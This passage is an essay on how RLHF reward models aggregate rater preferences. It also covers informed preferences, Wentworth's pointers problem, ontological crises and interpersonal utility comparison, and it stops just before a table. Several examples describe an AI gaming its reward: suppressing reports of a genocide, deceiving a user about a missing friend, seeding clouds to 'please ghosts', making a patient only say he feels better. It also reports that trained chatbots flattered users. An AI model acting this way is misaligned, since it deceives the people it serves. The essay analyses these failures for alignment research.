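Companies that train chatbots ask people to choose between answers, but usually don't ask for their reasons. A rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

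### From choices to scores

Write u(a) for the score of answer a. Most developers assume that a rater picks a over b with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, she picks each answer half the time, and with a gap of 2.2 she picks the higher-scored one 90% of the time. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this model of choice as the binary logit model, which economists had long used for consumers' choices.

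The function u takes the question and the answer's text as inputs, but no information about the rater. The good is therefore the text, which can be checked, is the same for every rater and does not change. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that such methods typically assume that all raters share one preference. The formula treats disagreement about the text as random error.

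But raters may see different things in the same text. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third.

### Two readings of one answer

Suppose the widow asks a chatbot whether to sell her ring. One answer explains how dealers price gold. The other offers sympathy and tells her she needn't decide yet. Some raters see the second answer as kind, and others think it dodges the question. Both groups may like kindness and dislike evasion to the same degree. In that case, they share v and differ in c in the notation U(x) = v(c(x)).

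Suppose the raters who see evasion pick the answer about gold 90% of the time, and those who see kindness pick it 10% of the time. A model fitted to the first group alone would score the gold answer higher by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and a model fitted to the second would score it lower by 2.2. If 60% of raters see evasion, the whole pool picks the gold answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. The fitted gap is then ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32, so the model rates the two answers as almost equally good, although neither group does. If 60% saw kindness instead, the gap would be −0.32 and the chatbot would learn to offer sympathy, even though both texts were the same as before.

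Real reward models don't reliably shrink the gap even this much. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described itself as a server and the other displayed a database prompt. Yet Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed, even when trained on every rater's choice instead of the majority's.

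"Safe" is no clearer than "helpful". *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, so they were judging a different object. Others judged the reply but thought that changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful remark. The instructions didn't settle whether it was. Ratings also differed between groups. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with college degrees tended to call the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe.

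Oesterling and colleagues attribute such disagreements to misunderstood tasks, ambiguous instructions or different values, and acknowledge that the last two are often hard to tell apart. Clearer instructions won't remove a real difference in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about the safety of chatbot replies because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings can't reconcile.

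Oesterling and colleagues listed features of the conversations and worked out which ones led each person to answer "unsafe". Like Lancaster, they used one table of features for everyone and separate weights for each person. They deliberately recorded what was in the text, not how to interpret it, so a difference in interpretation shows up as a difference in weights. They could not have recognised the raters who were judging the user if their list had left out what the user did.

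### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the general problem a name. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who she is or how she reads the instructions. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

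BC(a) = the average, over the alternatives b, of P(a over b)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Three people prefer blue to red and red to green, and two prefer red to green and green to blue. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so the reward model ranks red first, although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two. The order of red and blue therefore depends on what else the raters compared.

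Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, although they matter a great deal to the few students who need them. In general, no method can always even rank the alternatives by average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

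Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. Differences between the texts accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness half alone and 77% for the harmlessness half. The lower figure for the mixed data indicated that information was missing, but not what it was. Even so, when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, a version of their model rated the harmful answer higher for 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% for a standard model.

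Others have since built on the theorem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how far the Borda winner's average utility can fall below the best available, though the guarantee weakens as people choose more decisively. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also uses the time each rater takes, which helps show how strongly she prefers her choice, and proves that the average preference can then be recovered under its model. The paper tests this method on synthetic data and on choices between earlier and later rewards, so we don't know how well it works on chatbot answers.

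### What people say they want and what they reward

If a reward model has to account for what raters see in an answer, developers could start by asking raters what matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how much this would help. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people first said how important it was for an AI's answers to be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four chatbots' answers to each on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

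Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute high priority also rewarded it more, and measured each attribute in three ways. The first was computed from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative" or cautionary phrases for "safe". The second combined twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of the attribute. The third used only other participants' perceptions of the chatbot that wrote the answer. The table gives the average extra reward, in rating points, when a person's priority for an attribute and the attribute itself each rise by one standard deviation.

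| Measure of the attribute | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| A single feature of the text | 0.00 |
| Text features weighted to match perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the chatbot | 0.85 |

So people did reward the qualities they said they wanted, but only when the researchers measured those qualities by how people perceived them. The effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

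This result favours specifying goods by perception, though an observer can still check these perceptions by asking other people, as with Ladd's ice cream tasters. But the comparison is somewhat biased against text measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer, so another text measure might have done better. Perceptions of a chatbot are also averages over many people, which removes much of the noise. The gap between the second and third rows could be due to chance, and even 0.85 points is small when the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart.

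Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. People also thought longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints, so they may have rated them higher for the information they seemed to contain. The ratings alone don't show whether this was the reason or people just liked long answers.

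People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but people's relative priorities among the surveyed attributes didn't predict this weight. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length 6.16 points less weight, enough to cancel the average reward for it.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

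Asking people what they want assumes that they already know. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often don't. They distinguish four kinds of rating:

- A non-attitude, where the rater has no view but has to answer.
- A constructed preference, which she forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- A measurement artifact, such as a misread task.
- A genuine preference, which should stay much the same when someone asks again or words the question differently.

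Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including a case where one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the same person may have had a different impression each time, much as different people did of the widow's chatbot.

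These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They counted an inconsistency as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that trivial content produced only non-attitudes is close to true by definition. The 44 cases also don't show how common each kind is among consistent ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording on a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. On pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers conclude that he was responding to the wording. But the equivalence was their own judgement, and he may have taken the second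 request for an ordinary engineering problem.

Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Consistency checks also can't detect a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because her ratings are consistent even though they don't measure the same thing as her colleagues' ratings.

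Other evidence suggests that people's general views are steadier than their choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 PRISM participants the descriptions they had given two years earlier of how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% said the description still fitted, though it is easy to agree with one's own words. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after only three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that asking about a preference helps to create it. If so, researchers can't rely on repeated questioning to uncover a preference that was there beforehand.

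### Written criteria

Replacing "Which answer is better?" with a list of narrower questions, called a rubric, can make ratings more objective. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly people, a rubric might ask whether the route includes rest breaks. Anyone can check this, and every rater is answering the same question. Construal still matters, but mainly when somebody decides which questions to include.

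*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen partly because the worse answer often looked more impressive. The judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with rubrics written by people than with rubrics written by AI models. In *C2* (2026), a poor rubric was worse than none for one judge, which was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one.

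Rubrics work less well when experts can recognise quality but can't easily list its parts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they favoured the one intended to be better 67% of the time. Detailed rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce. It may be better to measure the quality itself than its parts, as with the richness of ice cream.

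Developers also write general principles for their models, but readers can interpret the same wording differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges OpenAI's published principles and asked whether various answers complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and many of their disagreements came from reading the same principle differently.

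### A reward model for each person

Developers can instead let the scores vary between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each type of person i a separate reward function:

rᵢ(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θᵢ

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ lists the answer's features and θᵢ gives that type's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a related method that learns a few basic scoring functions from everybody, then needs only a few comparisons to estimate a new person's weights on them. For the widow's question, one function might give higher scores to informative answers and another to sympathetic ones.

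These models allow people to score the same answer differently, but they use the same description of the answer for everyone and assume that each person's weights stay fixed. They could predict the choices of both groups of raters in the widow's case. But they would represent the difference as one in how much the raters value sympathy, when the two groups disagreed about whether the answer was sympathetic or evasive.

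So far, training a chatbot on one person's ratings has shown only a small gain over training it on everyone's. Kirk and colleagues had their 530 participants compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. After the first answer, people chose the version trained on their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time and the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time. This difference was borderline significant, and it was not significant when people ranked the chatbots after a full conversation. People chose the untrained version 22.0% of the time, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Some of what people liked was flattery, and both trained versions flattered more than the untrained one.

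Chen and colleagues reached a similar result by predicting people's ratings. A model trained on everyone's ratings ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, especially over the length of answers. But the typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well, so longer histories might make personal models more useful.

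### Asking raters why

A rater who explains that the sympathetic answer "dodged the question" tells the developers how she saw it. They can then clarify the instructions so that raters judge the same thing, or accept that people see the answer differently. Reasons can therefore help people share an understanding of a good, but developers still can't check whether an answer has that good without consulting the rater.

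In Chen and colleagues' data, the reasons people gave for choosing an answer closely matched how well they thought it did on the attribute they named, but barely matched the measured features of the text. So reasons are better evidence of how people see an answer than of which features made them see it that way. They are imperfect evidence even of how people see it, because people gave their reasons and perceptions together, after the conversation, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

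Few studies have tested training on reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added raters' reasons to their comparisons in control tasks. In blind tests, judges' preference scores for the resulting behaviour rose from 33% to 65% in one setting. But a version that added a standard statistical constraint instead of reasons scored 68%, so the reasons may not have been necessary. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used people's reasons and values to write a set of principles for a chatbot, and survey participants strongly preferred it to principles inferred from choices alone. But they were judging the principles, and two people can approve of "be supportive" while disagreeing about whether the chatbot's answer to the widow was supportive.

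## When a person's view of a good is mistaken

A rater can explain clearly what she sees in an answer and still be wrong about it, and a buyer can be wrong about a good in the same way. To explain why a man buys snake oil, an observer has to list it as a cure, as Hayek insisted, even though it won't cure him. An observer who wants to help the man, rather than predict what he will buy, may need to put a different good in his utility function.

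### A man who wants the wrong drug

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines that Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment and drug B does nothing for his type of pneumonia, but Ron thinks B is best and asks for it.

Suppose Ron values being cured at 100 and staying ill at 0. He thinks drug B has a 90% chance of curing him and drug A has a 30% chance, so he values B at 90 and A at 30. In fact, A has a 90% chance and B has none, so A is worth 90 and B is worth 0. He values being cured at 100 in both calculations, so his only mistake is about what the drugs do.

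One option is to give Ron B, which satisfies his desire as he understands it. This respects his request and may leave him content. But Ron wants to be cured, not just to have something he believes will cure him. If only his contentment mattered, his doctor could do just as well by giving him a sugar pill and a forged X-ray. Harsanyi argues that people want real success, love and respect, and wouldn't settle for an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference.

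Harsanyi would instead satisfy Ron's *informed preferences*, the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Ron would then prefer A. In the notation U(x) = v(c(x)), this corrects c and leaves v unchanged. The doctor can't observe these preferences, but he can infer them from what Ron already wants and from what well-informed patients choose. The doctor still may not force A on Ron. Harsanyi would allow coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable harm to the person or serious harm to bystanders. He thinks anyone may refuse to help with a mistake, though, for instance by not buying an alcoholic another drink.

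A third option is to give Ron what is objectively good for him. The philosopher Tim Scanlon argues that people want certain things because they understand that these make life better, not the other way round. If health is one of them, Ron should get A regardless of his preference. Harsanyi disagrees about the order of explanation, pointing out that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that couldn't enjoy company.

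The last two answers lead to the same conclusion about Ron, so his case gives no reason to prefer either one. They can lead to different conclusions about someone like Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Most lists of objective goods would include both pain relief and clear thought, but a list alone doesn't rank them. Freud knew what he was refusing, so on Harsanyi's view his own ranking determines which was better for him. A defender of the objective account could add weights to the list, but would then have to explain why Freud should accept them.

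### Whose information counts

Harsanyi admits in a note that nobody has direct access to the facts, so each observer has to define Ron's informed preferences using the best information that observer has. Two doctors who disagree about drug A will therefore attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Ron, using his own information, will conclude that his informed preferences are the ones he already has. Only people who agree about the medicine will share a specification.

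Information can also change the good itself. The philosopher James Griffin described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that "caviar with a trained palate" and "caviar with an untrained palate" are different outcomes, and that the man's informed preference is only for the first. The same distinction applies to the pub drinkers who tasted beer with vinegar in it, because those who knew about the vinegar beforehand liked the beer less. An informed drinker might say he would rather taste it without knowing about the vinegar, but he can no longer choose that.

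Harsanyi's solution works for Ron because his doctor also has the concept of a cure. But a patient in 1700 may have wanted his doctor to balance his humours, the four fluids that physicians once believed governed health. Modern doctors no longer believe in humours, so if one corrected all the patient's factual errors, part of the patient's utility function would no longer refer to anything.

### Things people value but can't observe

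The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers an AI that is trying to help a person. The person has a model of the world and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility according to that model:

E[u(X) | a]

Here X is the set of variables in her model, such as whether a friend is happy, and E is an average weighted by her own beliefs.

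A person cares about the actual values of the variables in her utility function, not her estimates of them. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she wants him to have lived happily, even if she never finds out. An AI that tricked her into believing he had would raise her estimate of her utility without giving her what she wants.

Second, most of these variables are latent, meaning she infers them and never observes them directly. Her eyes detect light, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. She can be wrong, since a smiling face may be hiding pain. Her behaviour may not reveal what she values, since she may care about strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect.

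Third, the variables belong to her model, and a more accurate model may have nothing that corresponds to them. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses her model, but it may not be able to calculate u if it uses its own.

Wentworth illustrates the first two steps with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, but she doesn't notice it in the pictures. She gives a low rank only to worlds where the pictures include news reports of mass graves. Suppose she rates the worlds as follows:

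| World | Her rating from the pictures | Her rating if she knew the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide | 10 | 10 |
| Genocide that nobody reports | 10 | 0 |
| Genocide in the news | 0 | 0 |

An AI trained on the first column would learn to avoid news of genocide rather than genocide itself. Suppose preventing the genocide would also make the pictures slightly drabber and lower her rating to 9. The AI would let the genocide happen and suppress the reports, because she would then give a rating of 10.

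The AI could instead ask her to rank its possible actions. But she can't foresee all their effects, and some actions may not fit her model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern thinker's model.

Harsanyi's answer still works in principle here, because the victims are real and she would rate the second world 0 if she knew about them. It is difficult to apply in practice, because the AI has to know what she cares about before it can tell her the relevant facts. The third step is a problem even for someone who has all the facts.

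### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth's example for the third step is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, discusses it in a 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*. He points out that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about whether they are happy. To create a real difficulty, he imagines a person whose whole morality depends on ghosts and who then learns that there aren't any. Until then, she had been honest and diligent, and had refrained from murdering her relatives, to please the ghosts of her ancestors.

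Demski describes three ways she might react:

- She could stop explaining her values in terms of ghosts but otherwise keep them, and go on thinking that lying is wrong.
- She could drop every value that she had explained in terms of ghosts, and keep only the rest, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- She could try to work out which values she would have had anyway and which ones her belief in ghosts had distorted.

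If she already knew how she would react and was happy with it, an AI could learn this about her and act accordingly. In Demski's hardest version, she doesn't trust her own reaction. She would eventually find something to believe, but she currently has no confidence that it would be right.

Harsanyi's definition doesn't give her a unique answer, because she could know every fact about ghosts and still have any of the three reactions. He could reply that her informed preferences are whatever she would settle on, but she doesn't trust the preferences she would settle on.

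Few people's values depend so heavily on one false belief. Demski has a more realistic example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model these problems in detail without any variable for depression, while the people it serves want to eliminate depression. The AI shouldn't merely convince them that depression is gone, but if it adopts their cruder model, it will treat them less effectively.

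### Translating a utility function

Nine years before Wentworth's essay, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. He finds a map φ that takes each state in the new model to one or more states in the old model, with probabilities. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states t that it maps to:

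U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U_old(t)

De Blanc chooses the map φ that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible. To predict what will happen in the new model if it moves left, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate back. If the maps in both directions are good, this prediction will be close to the one made directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

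His example is an agent in a corridor that it thinks has four squares. It wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program found the map in the second column below. The last column applies the same map to a different agent, which values the four old squares at 0, 10, 20 and 30.

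| New square | Matching old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step right adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 |

The first agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. Even for the corridor, his program settled on different maps from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

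A more basic weakness is that the method matches states by how they behave, not by why the agent values them. Suppose a perfect copy may have replaced the widow's ring. "Her own ring is in the drawer" and "a copy is in the drawer" look the same and respond the same way to her actions, so a map that swapped them would score as well as the correct one, although she values one ring at $5,000 and the other at $400.

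The method also always produces a translation, even if it is a poor one. If villagers believe that happy ghosts send rain, the closest match for "the ghosts are happy" in a modern model may be "it is raining". An AI using that translation would seed clouds to make the ghosts happy. Demski would prefer a method that could detect when no good translation exists.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests defining the utility function on a deliberately vague model and considering only detailed models that come with a map back to it. The agent can then learn which detailed model is right without losing track of what it values. This works if the vague model is vague enough to fit the right detailed model. A vague model of "illness" could accommodate both humours and bacteria, but one that mentioned humours would exclude modern medicine.

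### Revising only part of a utility function

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) asked which parts of a utility function should change when someone learns that one thing doesn't cause another. If you think a pill relieves headaches, how much you value taking it depends on whether you have a headache. Vassend argues that if you learn the pill does nothing, having a headache should no longer affect how much you value taking it.

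He draws the person's causal beliefs as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Under his condition, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xᵢ | direct effects of Xᵢ)

Each term is the value a variable adds once its direct effects are given. When the diagram changes, only the variables whose direct effects change need new terms.

For example, Ron's diagram has an arrow from "takes B" to "cured". Say being cured is worth 100, and taking B adds −5 because it tastes bad. When he learns that B doesn't work, the arrow disappears. He has to reconsider the −5, since "takes B" has lost its direct effect, but the 100 stays the same. This is the result we want, because he was wrong about the drug, not about wanting to be cured.

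In Demski's example, the diagram has an arrow from "I am honest" to "the ghosts are happy". Suppose happy ghosts are worth 50 and honesty adds value only by pleasing them. Removing the ghosts removes the 50, and the person has to decide what honesty is worth on its own. If she keeps her old values, she will give it a high number, and if she drops everything that depended on ghosts, she will give it 0. Vassend's condition therefore identifies what she has to revalue, but doesn't determine its new value.

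The condition also requires the diagram to include every shared effect of any two variables. For example, you might think your orange juice is unrelated to your medicine, and then learn that together they cause a nasty side effect. Vassend assumes that the person is certain of a single diagram without loops, and leaves uncertainty about the diagram for future work. Demski's account of depression, in which the problems reinforce one another, would need loops.

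### Concepts that different minds share

Translation would be much easier if people and AI systems used mostly the same concepts. Wentworth thinks some latent variables do correspond to things in the world. Even an alien with a very different model would notice that the Earth has many trees and that it could learn about the others by studying one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a match is guaranteed. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two regions of gas in a sealed box, and each uses latent variables that account for everything the two parts have in common. The person's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whatever variables the AI uses, if and only if she could work it out from either part alone. The gas's temperature approximately meets this condition, because a thermometer in either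 region gives nearly the same reading.

This is true because, if she can work out the temperature from either region alone, the regions share that information. The AI's variables account for everything the regions share, so they must determine the temperature too. Conversely, the AI might use a complete description of one region as its variable. Her variable can be a function of that description only if she can work it out from that region alone, and the same goes for the other region.

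The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. One observer might track only whether the coin usually lands heads, and another might track its exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether most of the flips in a batch were heads, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

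Ron's case fits this result fairly well. He and his doctor disagree about drug B, but they can agree about how chest X-rays and fevers go together. If either one alone is enough to tell whether the pneumonia has cleared, then "cured" should have a counterpart in any good medical model. Ghosts don't fit, because a believer has no pair of observations from which to work out reliably whether the ghosts are happy.

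Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that minds tend to share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Researchers find familiar human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This evidence is good for ordinary concepts such as dogs and trees, but weaker for the concepts that matter most to people's values. A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, objects that love and humour may be natural concepts for humans but not for AI systems, because they depend on how human minds work.

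Hayek's tools are another difficulty because a hammer and a steam hammer share a purpose rather than a physical pattern. An AI could learn the category by studying people as well as hammers, but then the concept depends on how people see things. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents has too few worked examples of different kinds of concept, and that its mathematics is too loosely connected to those examples. *The Plan* describes natural latents as only a first foothold. They identify which information matters over long distances, but not how a mind should represent it.

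Even when a shared concept exists, someone has to find it inside the AI and make the AI act on it. An AI may have the same concept of a cure as Ron and still try only to make him say he feels better.

### Preferences about how to revise

Demski doubts that translation is the right goal, even when it is possible, because people also have views about how to correct their own mistakes. He proposes that an AI use the models that people themselves believe track what they care about.

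Demski compares trusting an AI's estimate of something you care about to trusting an expert. Suppose a psychiatrist had just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might trust her judgement of how depressed you are more than your own, even if you couldn't follow her theory. In the same way, people could come to trust an AI's estimates without sharing its model. Demski stresses that they should believe its estimates match the truth, not merely their own opinions. An AI that aimed to match their opinions could succeed by deceiving them.

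This suggests an answer to the question Harsanyi left open of whose information should count. Ron's doctor may use his own knowledge of pneumonia if Ron thinks doctors judge drugs better than Ron does. The patient who believed in humours may likewise accept that bacteria caused his fever if he sees that doctors who believe in bacteria cure more people. The woman who believed in ghosts could ask for help thinking through her three options rather than have an AI choose one for her.

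But people can be wrong about whom to trust. If Ron trusts the salesman who recommended B more than he trusts his doctor, a rule based on his current trust would give him B again. Demski wants AI systems to learn the standards by which people judge reasoning, as well as their present opinions. Ron might agree, by his own standards, that a salesman who earns a commission on B is a poor judge of it. If he still trusted the salesman more after thinking it over, Harsanyi would say that he was mistaken about the facts, but Demski's rule would have no basis for overruling him.

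## Comparing and adding utilities across people

Suppose Ron's doctor has one dose of drug A and two patients who need it, Ron and someone else. Knowing exactly what Ron would want if he had all the facts doesn't tell the doctor who should get the dose. Ron's utility function assigns 100 to being cured and 0 to staying ill, but it would represent the same preferences with 1,000 in place of 100. The other patient's numbers are just as arbitrary, so comparing them with Ron's doesn't show who would benefit more.

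When people see a good differently, it is also unclear what to compare. If the widow and the dealer both claim her ring, a judge who wants to give it to whoever would gain more has to compare its value to her as a keepsake with its value to the dealer as gold. He could ask how much each would pay, but this works only if an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, however rich they are. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) call that assumption highly implausible.

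### Levels and differences

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Suppose the ticket would raise one friend's utility from 2 to 5 and another's from 6 to 10, in the same units. A utilitarian, who maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, would give it to the second friend because 4 is a larger gain than 3. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off would give it to the first friend.

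A utilitarian has to measure everyone's utility in the same unit but doesn't need a common zero, because adding 50 to all of one person's utilities doesn't change how much that person gains. Someone who puts the worst-off first has to know whose utility is lower, but not who gains more.

### One utility function for everyone

Harsanyi argues that people's basic desires are much alike. Almost everyone wants health, security, friendship, love, knowledge, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments, though not with the same intensity. If so, the widow and the dealer see the ring differently but want the same sorts of things from life. Shared desires aren't enough to compare their utilities, because people can rank the same desires differently. For example, two parents who both care about their work and their children may divide their time very differently.

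Harsanyi therefore moves the differences between people into the alternatives. Write Aᵢ for the resources available to person i, and Rᵢ for the characteristics that explain i's tastes, which come from genes, education and experience. Then

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Since Rᵢ explains every difference in taste, V must be the same for everyone. Suppose Ann has the gene variant that makes cabbage taste bitter and Ben doesn't. "Cabbage with Ann's constitution" and "cabbage with Ben's constitution" are different alternatives, and Ann and Ben could agree that the second is better, even though they seem to disagree about cabbage. Such a preference is called an extended preference. If V assigns 2 to the first alternative, 6 to the second and 0 to going without, a cook with one portion should give it to Ben. Arrow similarly held that everyone should have the same utility function if the list of goods includes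 "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate".

Nobody knows the psychological laws that V stands for. Harsanyi suggests that we instead imagine being in each person's position, with that person's attitudes, and ask which position we would prefer. He admits that we can't fully set aside our own attitudes, but thinks we can come close, much as a historian with strong political views can still write fairly about the past.

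He expects this to work for ordinary pleasures and calamities, but less well for culture. If people claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. But people see an object very differently in these cases, and the judge with the ring faces one of them.

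### Causes and objects of preference

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) thinks we can compare people's well-being, but not by using extended preferences. He objects that Harsanyi's argument treats the causes of a preference as if they were the things preferred.

Broome writes U(x; φ) for a person's utility, where x is what she has preferences about and φ is whatever causes those preferences. Take someone who cares more about comfort, c, and less about excitement, e, as her age, t, increases:

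U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Her preferences between comfort and excitement can't show whether she likes getting older, because age is only a cause of those preferences. If c = 100 and e = 10, and the logarithms are to base 10, U is 1.25 when she is 25 and 1.5 when she is 50, so she seems to be better off when she is older. If we multiply the function by 100/t, it still ranks every mix of comfort and excitement the same way at each age, but U is now 5 when she is 25 and 3 when she is 50. The semicolon in Broome's notation separates the causes of preferences from their objects.

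Broome then applies this to extended preferences. An extended alternative (a, χᵢ) means living in conditions a with the characteristics χ of person i. People's preferences between such alternatives have causes too, so the full function is U(x, χ; φ). If φ lists every cause, the function is the same for everyone, as Harsanyi wanted, but it contains a separate ranking for each value of φ. Broome suspects that Harsanyi missed this because the same items, such as education, appear both before the semicolon, as things a person imagines having, and after it, as things she actually has.

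Broome himself would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with an adviser's, and he expects an adviser to prefer the opposite. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

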